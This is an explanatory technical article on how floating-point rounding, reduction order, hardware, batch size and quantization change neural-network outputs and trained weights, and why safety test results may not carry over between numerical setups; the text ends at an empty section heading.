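# How numerical precision, nondeterminism and hardware change trained models and their safety properties

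## How computers round numbers, and why the same model can compute different results

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets its weights, which are the numbers it multiplies by. Computers do this arithmetic inexactly because they store each number in a fixed number of bits and round off whatever does not fit. The rounding depends on the number format, the chip, the software libraries and how many requests the machine processes together. These factors make up the numerical setup for training or running a model.

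Developers often test a model on one numerical setup and run it on another. For example, a company might measure how many harmful requests a language model refuses with its weights in a 16-bit format on research machines, then serve customers a smaller 4-bit copy on different chips, under a load that changes by the second. The safety test result may not hold for the model that customers use.

Rounding differences start in a late digit, so they matter little in most software, but they can change what a language model writes. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Under the simplest rule, the software picks the token with the highest logit. When two tokens nearly tie, a difference in a late digit can change which one is picked, and all the text that follows depends on that choice. *Understanding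 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs (the graphics processors on which most models run) or the GPU version can alter responses, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

### Number formats

Neural networks mostly compute in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation:

x = (−1)^s × m × 2^e

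The sign bit s makes the number positive or negative. The significand m, which lies between 1 and 2, holds the digits, and the exponent e moves the binary point. Because m always begins with a 1, that bit is not stored, but it counts toward the precision p. Numbers too small for this scheme, called subnormal numbers, begin with a 0 and have fewer significant digits.

Exponent bits determine a format's range, and significand bits determine how close neighbouring numbers are. The gaps widen as numbers grow. For example, *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (2020) gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive numbers in the 16-bit format BF16. Because of this, it makes sense to measure rounding error relative to the size of the number. The unit roundoff, u = 2^−p, is the largest relative error from rounding a number to the nearest value in a format.

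The figures below for the 16- and 32-bit formats come from *Half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018). Those for the two 8-bit floating-point formats come from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) and *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (Islam and Mikaitis, 2026).

| Format | Sign, exponent and stored fraction bits | Smallest normal number | Largest number | Unit roundoff |
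|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻²⁴ (0.00000006) |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻⁸ (0.0039) |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 0.000061 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹¹ (0.00049) |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 0.0156 | 448 | 2⁻⁴ (0.0625) |
| FP8 E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 0.000061 | 57,344 | 2⁻³ (0.125) |
| INT8 | 8-bit integer | 1 step | −128 to 127 steps | none; error up to half a step |
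| INT4 | 4-bit integer | 1 step | −8 to 7 steps | none; error up to half a step |

BF16, which Google introduced, keeps the full exponent of FP32 and drops most of the significand. It has about three decimal digits of precision, compared with four for FP16, but a number that fits in FP32 almost never overflows when converted to BF16. The same trade-off between range and precision led to two FP8 formats. Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values a network computes from its input), and E5M2 for gradients (the correction signals used in training).

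Even when two vendors use the same number format, their results can differ. *Golden Ruler* (2026) converted 1,000, which is too large for the E4M3 format, under two vendors' conventions. One gave 448, the largest value E4M3 can represent, and the other gave NaN ("not a number"), which marks an invalid result. The industry specification permits both results.

### Why addition depends on order

With 8 bits of significand, BF16 can hold every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. Computers usually round to the nearest available number and settle a tie by choosing the neighbour whose significand ends in 0. If each sum is rounded to BF16, the result of adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and the same happens with the second 1, so the total is 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is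 258.

- From left to right: 256 + 1 is 257, midway between 256 and 258, and the tie goes to 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again.
- The two ones first: 1 + 1 is 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which BF16 holds exactly.

Floating-point addition is not associative: (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), even when every step follows the rounding rule. Longer sums allow many more outcomes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which adding the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals. The errors also tend to grow with the length of the sum. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that shuffling lists of 64-bit numbers changed the total by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 numbers and by up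 to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a million.

Software commonly reduces this problem by multiplying 16-bit numbers but keeping the running total in FP32, and rounding to 16 bits only at the end. Changing the order of addition then alters a late digit of the FP32 total, and the final rounding may remove the difference. Sometimes the rounding enlarges it instead. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813… and 0.2. Their sum is almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring FP16 numbers, 23.375 and 23.390625. One order of addition in FP32 gives a total above the midpoint and the other does not, so rounding turns a difference in about the eighth digit into one in the fourth.

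### What sets the order

A reduction adds many numbers into one, and the reduction order is the order in which it combines the partial sums. According to *LLM-42* (2026), reductions occur in a language model during matrix multiplication, attention (the step in which a token draws on earlier tokens), normalization, and the exchange of results between chips. Each entry of a matrix product is typically a sum of thousands of products.

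**Kernel choice.** A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library contains many kernels for matrix multiplication and selects among them based on the chip and the shape of the matrices (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026). Cankaya found no pattern in these choices and had to catalogue them shape by shape (*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, 2026). The choices also change with the software version. On the same chip model, moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, changed the internal values of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1 to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 left every bit unchanged.

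A matrix kernel cuts the output into tiles and assigns each tile to one of the chip's cores. The order in which numbers are added depends on the size of the blocks in which a core works through a sum. Having fewer tiles than cores can also change the order. For example, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 entries in tiles of 128 by 128 makes 64 tiles, which would leave 44 of an NVIDIA A100's 108 cores idle. To use the idle cores, a "split-K" kernel has two cores each add up half of a long sum, then adds the halves. This changes ((a + b) + c) + d into (a + b) + (c + d). Attention kernels split sums over long texts in the same way.

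Cores can also use **atomic additions** to add their partial results directly to one shared total. The hardware guarantees that every result is added, but the order depends on which core finishes first.

**The number of chips.** Large models run on several chips at once. In tensor parallelism the chips share out each weight matrix, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, show that the direction of the cut matters. If each chip holds some of the columns, it computes complete entries of the output and nothing changes. If each holds some of the rows, it computes only part of every entry, and the result is a sum over C chips:

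XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

The long sum is split into one part per chip, so going from two chips to eight changes where it is split. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip whole layers of the network, so it doesn't split the sums. Cankaya ran one model this way on one, two and four chips and got bit-for-bit identical results.

Different generations of GPU can get different results from the same calculation. Their tensor cores multiply and add small blocks of numbers in an order fixed in hardware. On an A100, each step adds eight BF16 products to the running total by aligning all of them with the largest and cutting off the bits that fall outside a fixed window. Other generations use windows of other widths, and researchers have measured the resulting differences. *Floating-point arithmetic*, a survey, notes that most ordinary processors follow the IEEE 754 standard for rounding, while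 machine-learning cores are far from doing so and often lack clear documentation. Islam and Mikaitis point out that the industry specification for the newest 8-bit and 4-bit formats does not prescribe the order or internal precision of a sum. Chips also differ in how they approximate functions such as exponentials, which causes discrepancies unrelated to order.

Batch size can change the result for a request, because a server stacks the requests it handles together into one matrix. More requests add rows, and the new shape may lead the server to use a different kernel, tile size or split. Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a large matrix, once alone and once as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms run up to a million.

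*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) defines a kernel as batch invariant when a request's output is the same regardless of what else is in its batch. Standard kernels lack this property, though engineers have written some that have it. No information leaks between requests. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of neighbouring requests sometimes changed the result, but their content never did. Batches of four and five, for example, sometimes gave identical bits. When a model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size had no effect, apparently because the matrices were so large that the library always used the same kernel.

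### Nondeterminism and repeatable differences

People use "nondeterminism" for two situations that call for different tests. Strictly, it means that the same program, with the same inputs on the same machine, gives different results from one run to the next. Atomic additions cause this. People also use the word when a change of chip, library or batch size changes the result, even though each setup gives the same result every time.

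Most of the variation in a finished model's results is repeatable, meaning that the same conditions produce the same results. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. Cankaya found the same for whole language models under constant conditions, even across individual cards of one chip model from two cloud providers, except for some models with integer weights. One such version of Qwen 3 8B gave identical results on every run with one kernel but varied from run to run with another, whose code contained atomic additions. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) calls such additions uncommon in today's inference, the running of a finished model. Zhang and colleagues, however, count split sums and exchanges between chips among the operations whose order can vary with timing. The disagreement is largely about implementation, because a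 split sum varies from run to run if the cores combine their parts by atomic addition but repeats exactly if a separate step combines them in a fixed order.

A repeatable difference can still look like chance to a customer, because the server's load determines the batch size, and that load depends on other customers and can't be seen from outside. According to Cankaya, the operator could reproduce an answer by recording the chip model, the exact weights, how the chips share the work, the software versions (including any custom kernels), and the batch size at each step. Cankaya also ranks the influences on the result roughly by size, with number format first, then the implementation of attention, then the chip model. Batch size and tensor parallelism are among the smaller influences.

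Repeating a safety test averages out random variation between runs, but it does not reveal consistent differences between setups. A laboratory that asks a model the same question a hundred times on one setup, always taking the top-scoring token, may get the same refusal every time and not learn that the model complies on another setup.

Training is more exposed to nondeterminism in the strict sense because it includes a backward pass, which computes the gradients and where atomic additions are more common. Cankaya points to them in parts of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention library, and in normalization kernels. Deterministic alternatives exist, and frontier developers have begun to prefer them.

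Fixing the seed does not remove the problem. A seed is the number from which a program derives its random choices, such as the initial weights, the order of the training data or the draw of the next token. It does not fix the reduction order, which involves no random draw. *Reproducibility* (2026), a manual page for PyTorch, the most common software for training networks, warns that results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between a CPU and a GPU even with identical seeds. Srivastava and colleagues held the seed, the data order and the software version constant, switched on the library's deterministic settings, and still obtained different trained weights on three types of GPU. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that the output of image generators on GPUs depends on the batch even with a fixed seed.

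### Quantization

The differences so far come from the same numbers in another order. Quantization changes the numbers themselves, by storing them in a coarser format. In its simplest form it divides a value x by a step s, rounds to a whole number, and multiplies back:

q = clip(round(x / s), q_min, q_max)

x̂ = s × q

The computer stores q, and "clip" limits it to the range of the format. Some versions also add an offset so that the range need not be centred on zero. Rounding changes a value that isn't clipped by at most half a step.

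The rounding error depends on the step, which is commonly set to the largest magnitude in a group of numbers divided by the largest integer available. In INT4, with 7 as the largest integer, the weights 0.70, 0.12, −0.33 and 0.04 have a step of 0.1 and become 0.7, 0.1, −0.3 and 0. If the first weight were 7.0, the step would be 1 and the other three would all become zero. Because one outlier can make the other numbers in its group round to zero, engineers give each small block of numbers its own step. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on weights, activations and gradients from Llama-3.1-8B. With one step for a whole channel, the largest value was typically 6.2 times the root-mean-square value of its group, compared with 2.5 times for blocks of 32 numbers. The same procedure works for FP8 and 4-bit floating point, except that each value is rounded to the nearest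 number in the format instead of the nearest integer.

What engineers quantize matters as much as how coarsely they do it:

- **Weights** stay the same after training, so their rounding error is the same for every prompt.
- **Activations** depend on the input, and so does their error. In language models a few tokens produce very large activations that stretch the range for all the rest. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, describe activation quantization as sensitive to a shift in the kind of input. That is a reason for care with safety tests, whose prompts may look little like the text on which someone chose the step.
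- **The key-value cache** holds what the model has computed about earlier tokens, so that it need not compute it again. Every later token reads from this cache, and errors in it can build up over a long answer.

A shorthand such as W4A8 means 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations.

The methods also differ in when they quantize. Post-training quantization converts a finished model without further training. Quantization-aware training applies the rounding formula during training so that the weights adapt to it. The arithmetic usually stays in floating point, and the program keeps a precise master copy of the weights so that small updates are not lost. In BF16, for example, 1 + 1/256 rounds to 1, so without the master copy a weight of 1 would stay at 1 however many upward steps of that size it received. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would give training no direction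 in which to change the weights, so the backward pass treats the rounding step as if it were not there.

When a model is trained in low precision, the chip actually multiplies the low-precision numbers. Chen and colleagues count six quantizations for each layer trained this way, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. This rounding helps determine the model's final weights.

### Where the setup can change in a model's life

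**Pretraining** teaches a language model to predict text and takes weeks on thousands of processors. The developer chooses the number format for the matrix products, the type and number of chips, how to divide the work among them, and the library versions, and may change several of these during training. Each weight update contains rounding error that depends on these choices, and the next update starts from the result, so a different setup produces different weights.

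**Post-training** turns a pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and the training program raises the probability of the better ones. Zhang and colleagues describe why this normally involves two numerical setups at once. One program generates the answers, with each weight matrix split over several chips for speed, while another computes the updates without splitting the matrices that way. The two programs compute different probabilities for the same text from identical weights, which is called training-inference mismatch. The update rule assumes that the answers came from the model being updated, but with a mismatch they come from a slightly different one. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of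 many sub-networks, because a tiny change can send a token to different sub-networks.

**Serving** begins when the weights are final. The operator can then change the chips, the libraries, the number of chips per copy of the model and the number format. The batch size also changes, without anyone choosing it. *DiFR* (2025) reports that real deployments often mix several software stacks, custom kernels and GPU types, so two customers who send the same prompt at the same moment may be using different setups. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloads them makes these choices, and may use a 4-bit copy that the developer never tested.

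## Error analysis and tests of individual chips

Numerical analysts have long studied how rounding errors grow in a sum, and their results give upper bounds on how much a change in numerical setup can alter the values inside a network. Other researchers test the chips, because manufacturers mostly do not document how their matrix units add numbers.

### How large the error in a sum can be

Suppose a computer adds n numbers one after another and rounds after each addition. Each rounding multiplies the running total by 1 + δ, where δ is no larger than the unit roundoff u. Hallman (2021), in *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, writes the final error as one term per addition: the partial sum at that point, times its δ, times the later factors of 1 + δ. The later factors stay close to 1 while n × u is small. No partial sum can exceed the sum of the absolute values, and there are n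 − 1 additions, so to a close approximation

|computed sum − true sum| ≤ (n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

This holds for any reduction order, so two orders can differ by at most twice the right-hand side.

Sums in a language model of about 8 billion parameters commonly have n = 4,096 terms. If the running total is in FP32, (n − 1) × u is about 0.00024. In BF16 it is about 16, so the bound allows an error 16 times the sum of the terms' absolute values, which makes it useless. That is one reason to keep running totals in FP32 even when the inputs are in BF16. Even in FP32, the bound can be large relative to the result when large positive and negative terms cancel. If the absolute values add up to 1,000 and the true sum is 1, the bound allows an error of 0.24, or 24% of the result.

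Actual errors are usually far smaller than worst-case bounds, mainly because upward and downward roundings partly cancel. An old rule of thumb replaces n in the bound with its square root, which for 4,096 terms means 64 in place of 4,095. According to Hallman, the numerical analysts Higham and Mary turned this rule into a theorem by assuming that rounding errors are independent and average zero. *Probabilistic Error Analysis For Sequential Summation of Real Floating Point Numbers* (2021) reports that such probabilistic bounds are typically two orders of magnitude tighter than worst-case ones. Even these bounds tend to overestimate the error. When Hallman simulated FP16 and BF16 sums of random numbers between −1 and 1, the actual errors were about ten times smaller than the probabilistic bounds.

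Rounding error also depends on how the additions are grouped. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation Algorithms* (2021) gives error bounds that depend on the height of the addition tree, which is the longest chain of additions that any number passes through. Adding 4,096 numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on takes 12 levels, so each number goes through 12 roundings, compared with up to 4,095 when adding from left to right.

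The square-root rule fails when the rounding errors all have the same sign. For example, adding 1 to 256 a thousand times in BF16 gives an error of 1,000, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 each time.

### When a small error changes the token

Errors from every layer of a language model end up in its logits. Suppose a change of setup moves each logit by at most e. The top logit can fall by e while the runner-up rises by e, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2e. The top token can therefore change only if the two highest logits are within 2e of each other. With e = 0.01, for example, logits of 14.30 and 14.10 will keep their order, while 14.30 and 14.29 might swap, though not if the errors move both by the same amount in the same direction.

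*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives a real example from a classifier of clothing images. For one image, two Intel processors and an AMD processor all chose "Shirt", with a confidence of 0.98742348 on the Intel chips and 0.98742346 on the AMD chip. For another image, which the researchers had to search for, the Intel chips chose "Shirt" at 0.50000011 and the AMD chip chose "Coat" at 0.49999996. The arithmetic differed by a similar tiny amount for both images, but only the second was close enough to the boundary for the difference to change the label. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that read medical images.

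In practice, e is hard to find. Chaining the worst-case bound through dozens of layers gives a number far too large to use, so researchers measure how much the logits move on sample prompts. The logits may move more on other prompts. Storing the logits in a coarse format can also create ties. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range that differ by 0.05 can round to the same value.

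A long answer gives a rare change many chances to happen. If the chance of a different token is p at every step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one change in T tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 0.1% and T = 1,000, this probability is about 63%. With p = 0.01%, it is about 10% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Real near-ties are unevenly spread, because a model may be almost certain of the next token in one place and undecided in another. The formula counts only the first change, since after it the two texts differ and so do the logits.

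### Updates that disappear

Without an FP32 master copy, a BF16 weight of 1.0 stays the same when training adds 0.001 to it, because the next BF16 number is 1.0078 and the sum rounds back to 1.0. With a master copy, which the program rounds to BF16 only for the matrix multiplications, such updates add up. After four of them the master copy reaches 1.004, which is past the midpoint between the two BF16 numbers, so it rounds to 1.0078.

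Singh (2026) states in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* that a weight stored in BF16 loses every update smaller than 1/512 of its value, and some updates up to 1/256 of it. An update of 0.00001, a normal size in fine-tuning, therefore cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004.

Singh fine-tuned models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, and counted every 100 steps how many weights an update had left unchanged. Without a master copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to BF16 weights at every count. The effect on the final model's performance depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. For π0.5, the larger of two models, the master copy raised the success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 89.0% to 97.7% at the default learning rate, and from 5.1% to 80.9% at a tenth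 of that rate. Both versions were still undertrained at the lower rate, so the second gap may overstate what a full training run would show. Developers watching the training loss, a measure of error during a run, would have had little warning of that gap, because the loss fell to 0.25 without the master copy and 0.19 with it.

In 9 of 12 open codebases for such models, Singh found a default or documented recipe that stores trainable weights in BF16 without a master copy. Five of the nine train only small add-on matrices, at learning rates where updates of typical size survive. Language models lose updates in the same way. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes a 40-step training check on Qwen2.5-0.5B without a master copy. At a learning rate of 0.000005, 93% of the weights stayed bit-for-bit identical, and the model moved half as far as it did with the copy. At a tenth of that rate,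 99% stayed identical and it moved a tenth as far.

An FP32 master copy of the weights keeps updates from being lost during training, but it leaves two versions of the model. In reinforcement learning, the training program updates the FP32 weights, while a BF16 copy generates the answers. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that only 0.4 to 0.5% of the BF16 weights of Qwen3-1.7B changed per step, so the copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) similarly reports that less than 0.6% of another model's BF16 weights changed per step.

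The lag can be large enough to alter results. In one experiment by Gao and Gao, a single update raised an FP32 model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 17% to 84%, while the BF16 copy stayed at 19% through three updates. They also report that saved FP32 weights can score 12 to 50 points below the BF16 copy made from them. The BF16 copy did better because the reinforcement learning had scored only its answers. A developer who tests one version and releases the other has therefore not tested the released model.

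### How researchers probe a matrix unit

Researchers find out how a matrix unit adds by feeding it chosen numbers and comparing the output bit by bit with what each possible design would give. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) tested how many products AMD's MI300 chips add at once. They set the running total to 1 and the first product to 2⁻²⁴, then moved a second product of 2⁻²⁴ from position to position, keeping all the others at zero. FP32 numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart, so adding a single 2⁻²⁴ to 1 is only half a step, and the sum rounds back to 1. If the unit adds both small products before it rounds, they make a full step, and the output is 1 + 2⁻²³. This was the output when the second product was in any position up to the eighth, so the unit adds eight products at a time.

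Surprisingly, the sum that NVIDIA's V100 computes can depend on which factors make up a product. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) added two products of 2⁻²³ to 1.5 × 1.5 on the V100 and got 2.25 + 2⁻²². When they replaced 1.5 × 1.5 with 1 × 2.25, the two small products were lost and the output was 2.25. The V100 aligns products by the exponents of their factors before adding them. Those exponents sum to 0 for 1.5 × 1.5 and to 1 for 1 × 2.25, so the first calculation keeps one more low bit.

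The table shows what these two studies found for 16-bit inputs with an FP32 result.

| Chip | Products added at a time | Treatment of low bits |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 (FP16 only) | cuts off everything past 23 fractional bits |
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | cuts off everything past 24 |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 16 | cuts off everything past 25 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 in FP16, 2 in BF16 | adds exactly, then rounds once to the nearest number |
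| AMD MI210 and MI250 | 4 in FP16, 2 or 4 in BF16 | adds in pairs, rounds each result to the nearest number, and turns subnormal numbers into zero |
| AMD MI300 | 8 | cuts off product bits past 24, rounds down while adding the running total, then rounds to the nearest number |

By these measurements, moving 16-bit work from an H100 to a B200 doesn't change the arithmetic of a single step, although the library may run a different kernel. Moving FP8 work can change it, because the H100's FP8 unit keeps 13 fractional bits and the B200's keeps 25. When one product in a sum is 1, the H100's unit drops anything below about 0.00012 from the others. The arithmetic can also differ between two FP8 kernels on the same H100, because the chip has an instruction that converts FP8 numbers to FP16 and uses the FP16 unit.

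We can trust these reconstructions more when the tests cover more of the input space. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their software models with real chips on about ten million random inputs and corrected the models until every bit matched. But even a short FP8 sum of 16 products has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, and the team learned of one rule for extremely small numbers only after a user reported a mismatch. Studies have also disagreed about the MI100. Earlier work found that it keeps three extra bits when it lines up numbers, whereas Khattak and colleagues found that it adds exactly.

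Other teams have done this with different tools. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes using automated theorem provers to find inputs that reveal how a chip does its arithmetic, and reports that the order of terms inside a single instruction does not affect the result. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a set of tests that make it possible to reproduce NVIDIA's matrix results bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Making two chips agree at full speed is harder than reproducing one chip's results in slow software. Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make the small matrix products computed by these units match across devices, so engineers have to write kernels that work around the differences.

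A kernel groups the terms of a sum in its own way, in addition to following the chip's rules. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, from September 2026, shows how to recover this grouping from NVIDIA's closed cuBLAS library. The test uses 1,024, −1,024 and a number r so small that adding it to 1,024 changes nothing. If all three fall in the same partial sum, r is lost before the large numbers cancel, and the output is zero. If the large pair falls in a different partial sum, it cancels there and r remains in the output. In a sum of 576 terms, the researchers put r first and moved the pair along. The output stayed at zero until the pair reached position 192, and further steps showed that the kernel had split the sum into three parts of 192.

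The team used the rules recovered this way to write its own kernels and compared them with cuBLAS on 110,813 random matrix shapes on an NVIDIA GB300. The outputs matched bit for bit on all but 60 shapes. Those 60 differed because of a bug in cuBLAS, which omitted the last terms of some very long sums. Switching libraries can therefore change which numbers a kernel adds, as well as their order.

### Differences between machines and between runs

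In earlier work, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme measured how often results differed by running trained image classifiers on 75 platforms, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs, using a 2021 version of the TensorFlow library. The same model produced up to 26 different outputs from the same input. On CPUs, they traced the differences to the number of values a processor handles per instruction and the number of cores sharing the work. When more cores shared the work, each had too little to use the instructions that handle the most values at once, so some chips whose results had differed began to produce the same results.

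On GPUs, outputs varied between runs because the software did not always choose the same method for convolutions, the main operation in image networks. The library timed each available method once, just before the first use, and kept the fastest. Chance delays could change which method it kept, and 33 runs of the same model on the same GPU produced six sequences of methods and four different outputs. The predicted label rarely changed on natural images, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the variation.

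Lower precision sometimes reduced disagreement between processors. On a set of ordinary processors, one model gave nine different outputs in FP32 but three in FP16, because coarser rounding removed many small differences. The groups of processors that agreed with each other seemed to follow no pattern.

In 2024 Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured how much single operations vary from run to run. They ran the PyTorch operations documented as nondeterministic 10,000 times on an H100, and only a handful varied. For those, the average relative difference between outputs was at most about 0.000005. In long sums of positive numbers, the variation grew with the square root of the sum's length, as the rule of thumb predicts, but it grew faster when the numbers had both signs. Differences this small were enough that no two of 1,000 repeated training runs produced the same weights.

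### Whether rounding errors behave like random noise

Many analyses treat rounding errors as independent random noise with an average of zero. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024), for example, applies probabilistic bounds to tensor cores. If the errors in the logits were independent and followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then a gap of Δ between the two best logits would give

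chance of a different top token = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. One could then measure σ on a chip and calculate how often its answers would change.

Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, tested this formula by multiplying random inputs by a random matrix, once alone and once in a batch of 16. The 1,024 outputs of each multiplication stood in for logits. The formula predicted that the top output would change in 1.36% of trials in BF16 and 0.17% in FP16, but it changed in none of 10,000. Yashwanth also measured how errors in different outputs vary together and found that this shared variation made up 9% of the total in BF16 and 47% in FP16. Yashwanth concluded that batching error is structured, shifting many outputs together and so preserving their ranking.

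The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. Rounding sometimes makes the two best outputs equal, and the formula then gives a 50% chance of a change even if neither output moves. Such ties could account for the predicted changes, since BF16 numbers are eight times as far apart as FP16 numbers and the BF16 prediction is eight times the FP16 one. The 9% and 47% are also hard to interpret without a comparison against simulated independent noise. With 1,024 outputs and 10,000 trials, chance correlations alone would make up about 89% of the total if the noise were independent and normal, and much less if errors were rare.

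There are reasons to doubt that rounding errors are independent. NVIDIA's matrix units cut off low bits, so when they add positive numbers, the errors all make the total too small and accumulate instead of cancelling. In Gao and Gao's experiments, the gap between a master weight and its BF16 copy kept the same sign for many steps. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that the variation in sums built only from atomic additions was not normally distributed. Hallman notes that the probabilistic error bounds hold without further assumptions for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. For the fixed rounding that chips normally use, the bounds are a rule of thumb.

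The worst-case bound and the margin argument still hold despite these doubts, because neither assumes that errors are random. Estimates that assume randomness can be too high or too low, so finding out how often answers change requires counting the changes. Shared errors may leave the ranking of tokens unchanged, as Yashwanth suggests, or they may push one token up on every run.

None of these studies counted refusals. A developer can't use a bound on the logits to work out how many harmful prompts make a model almost equally likely to refuse or comply, and a different token may only replace one word with a synonym. The chip tests used artificial inputs, often sums in which all but a few numbers were zero. They show that two setups compute different numbers and roughly how different, but finding out whether a model behaves differently requires running the whole model on real prompts.

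## Experiments that repeat a training run

Researchers train the same network more than once to find out whether rounding changes what it learns. In a same-seed rerun, they keep the code, data and seed the same, so only the arithmetic can differ. Unless the developers force bitwise identical training, the two runs end with different weights, as all 1,000 runs by Shanmugavelu and colleagues did. The two networks can still behave alike, but a developer who has tested one for safety needs to know whether the result would hold for the other.

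### Changing one bit of one weight

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how much each source of randomness in training contributes to the differences between finished models. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each source, they trained 100 models, varying only that source. One source was the ordinary nondeterministic mode of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels. In one test, it changed the result of a single operation by only about 0.003%.

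They then removed all of this randomness and, at the start of each run, changed one randomly chosen weight to the next larger or smaller FP32 number.

| What varied between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
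| cuDNN's nondeterminism | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by one bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

All the rows are nearly the same. Two models with about 90% accuracy disagree on roughly one image in ten, whether they started from unrelated weights or from weights that differed in a single bit. Training amplifies small differences up to a limit, so the size of the original difference hardly matters. Any change in rounding that alters even one weight early in training can therefore change the final model as much as a new seed would.

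In the pair of runs that Summers and Dinneen describe in detail, one weight changed from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, one model had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%. By the end of training, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%. Their cross-entropy, a measure of error that grows when a model gives the right answer a low probability, was 0.3519 and 0.34335.

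From these figures they calculated a condition number, which is the change in the result divided by the change in the input. Neighbouring FP32 numbers of that size are about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so for cross-entropy

(0.3519 − 0.34335) / (4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁷

The condition number is huge because a tiny change to one weight is enough to produce a different model. It doesn't measure how different the model can become, so it isn't a slope. If it were, moving the weight by 0.001 would change the cross-entropy by 18,000. Replacing every initial weight changes the cross-entropy by about as much as flipping the one bit does.

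The result held on other tasks, with some exceptions. In a small language model, a one-bit change made pairs of models disagree on 17.7% of predictions, compared with 17.4% when all sources of randomness varied. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%. On handwritten digits, an easy task, they were 0.30% and 0.56%, so the one-bit change had about half the effect. In networks without a hidden layer, a one-bit change did not alter any test predictions. Adding one hidden layer made training unstable.

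### When in training a small difference matters

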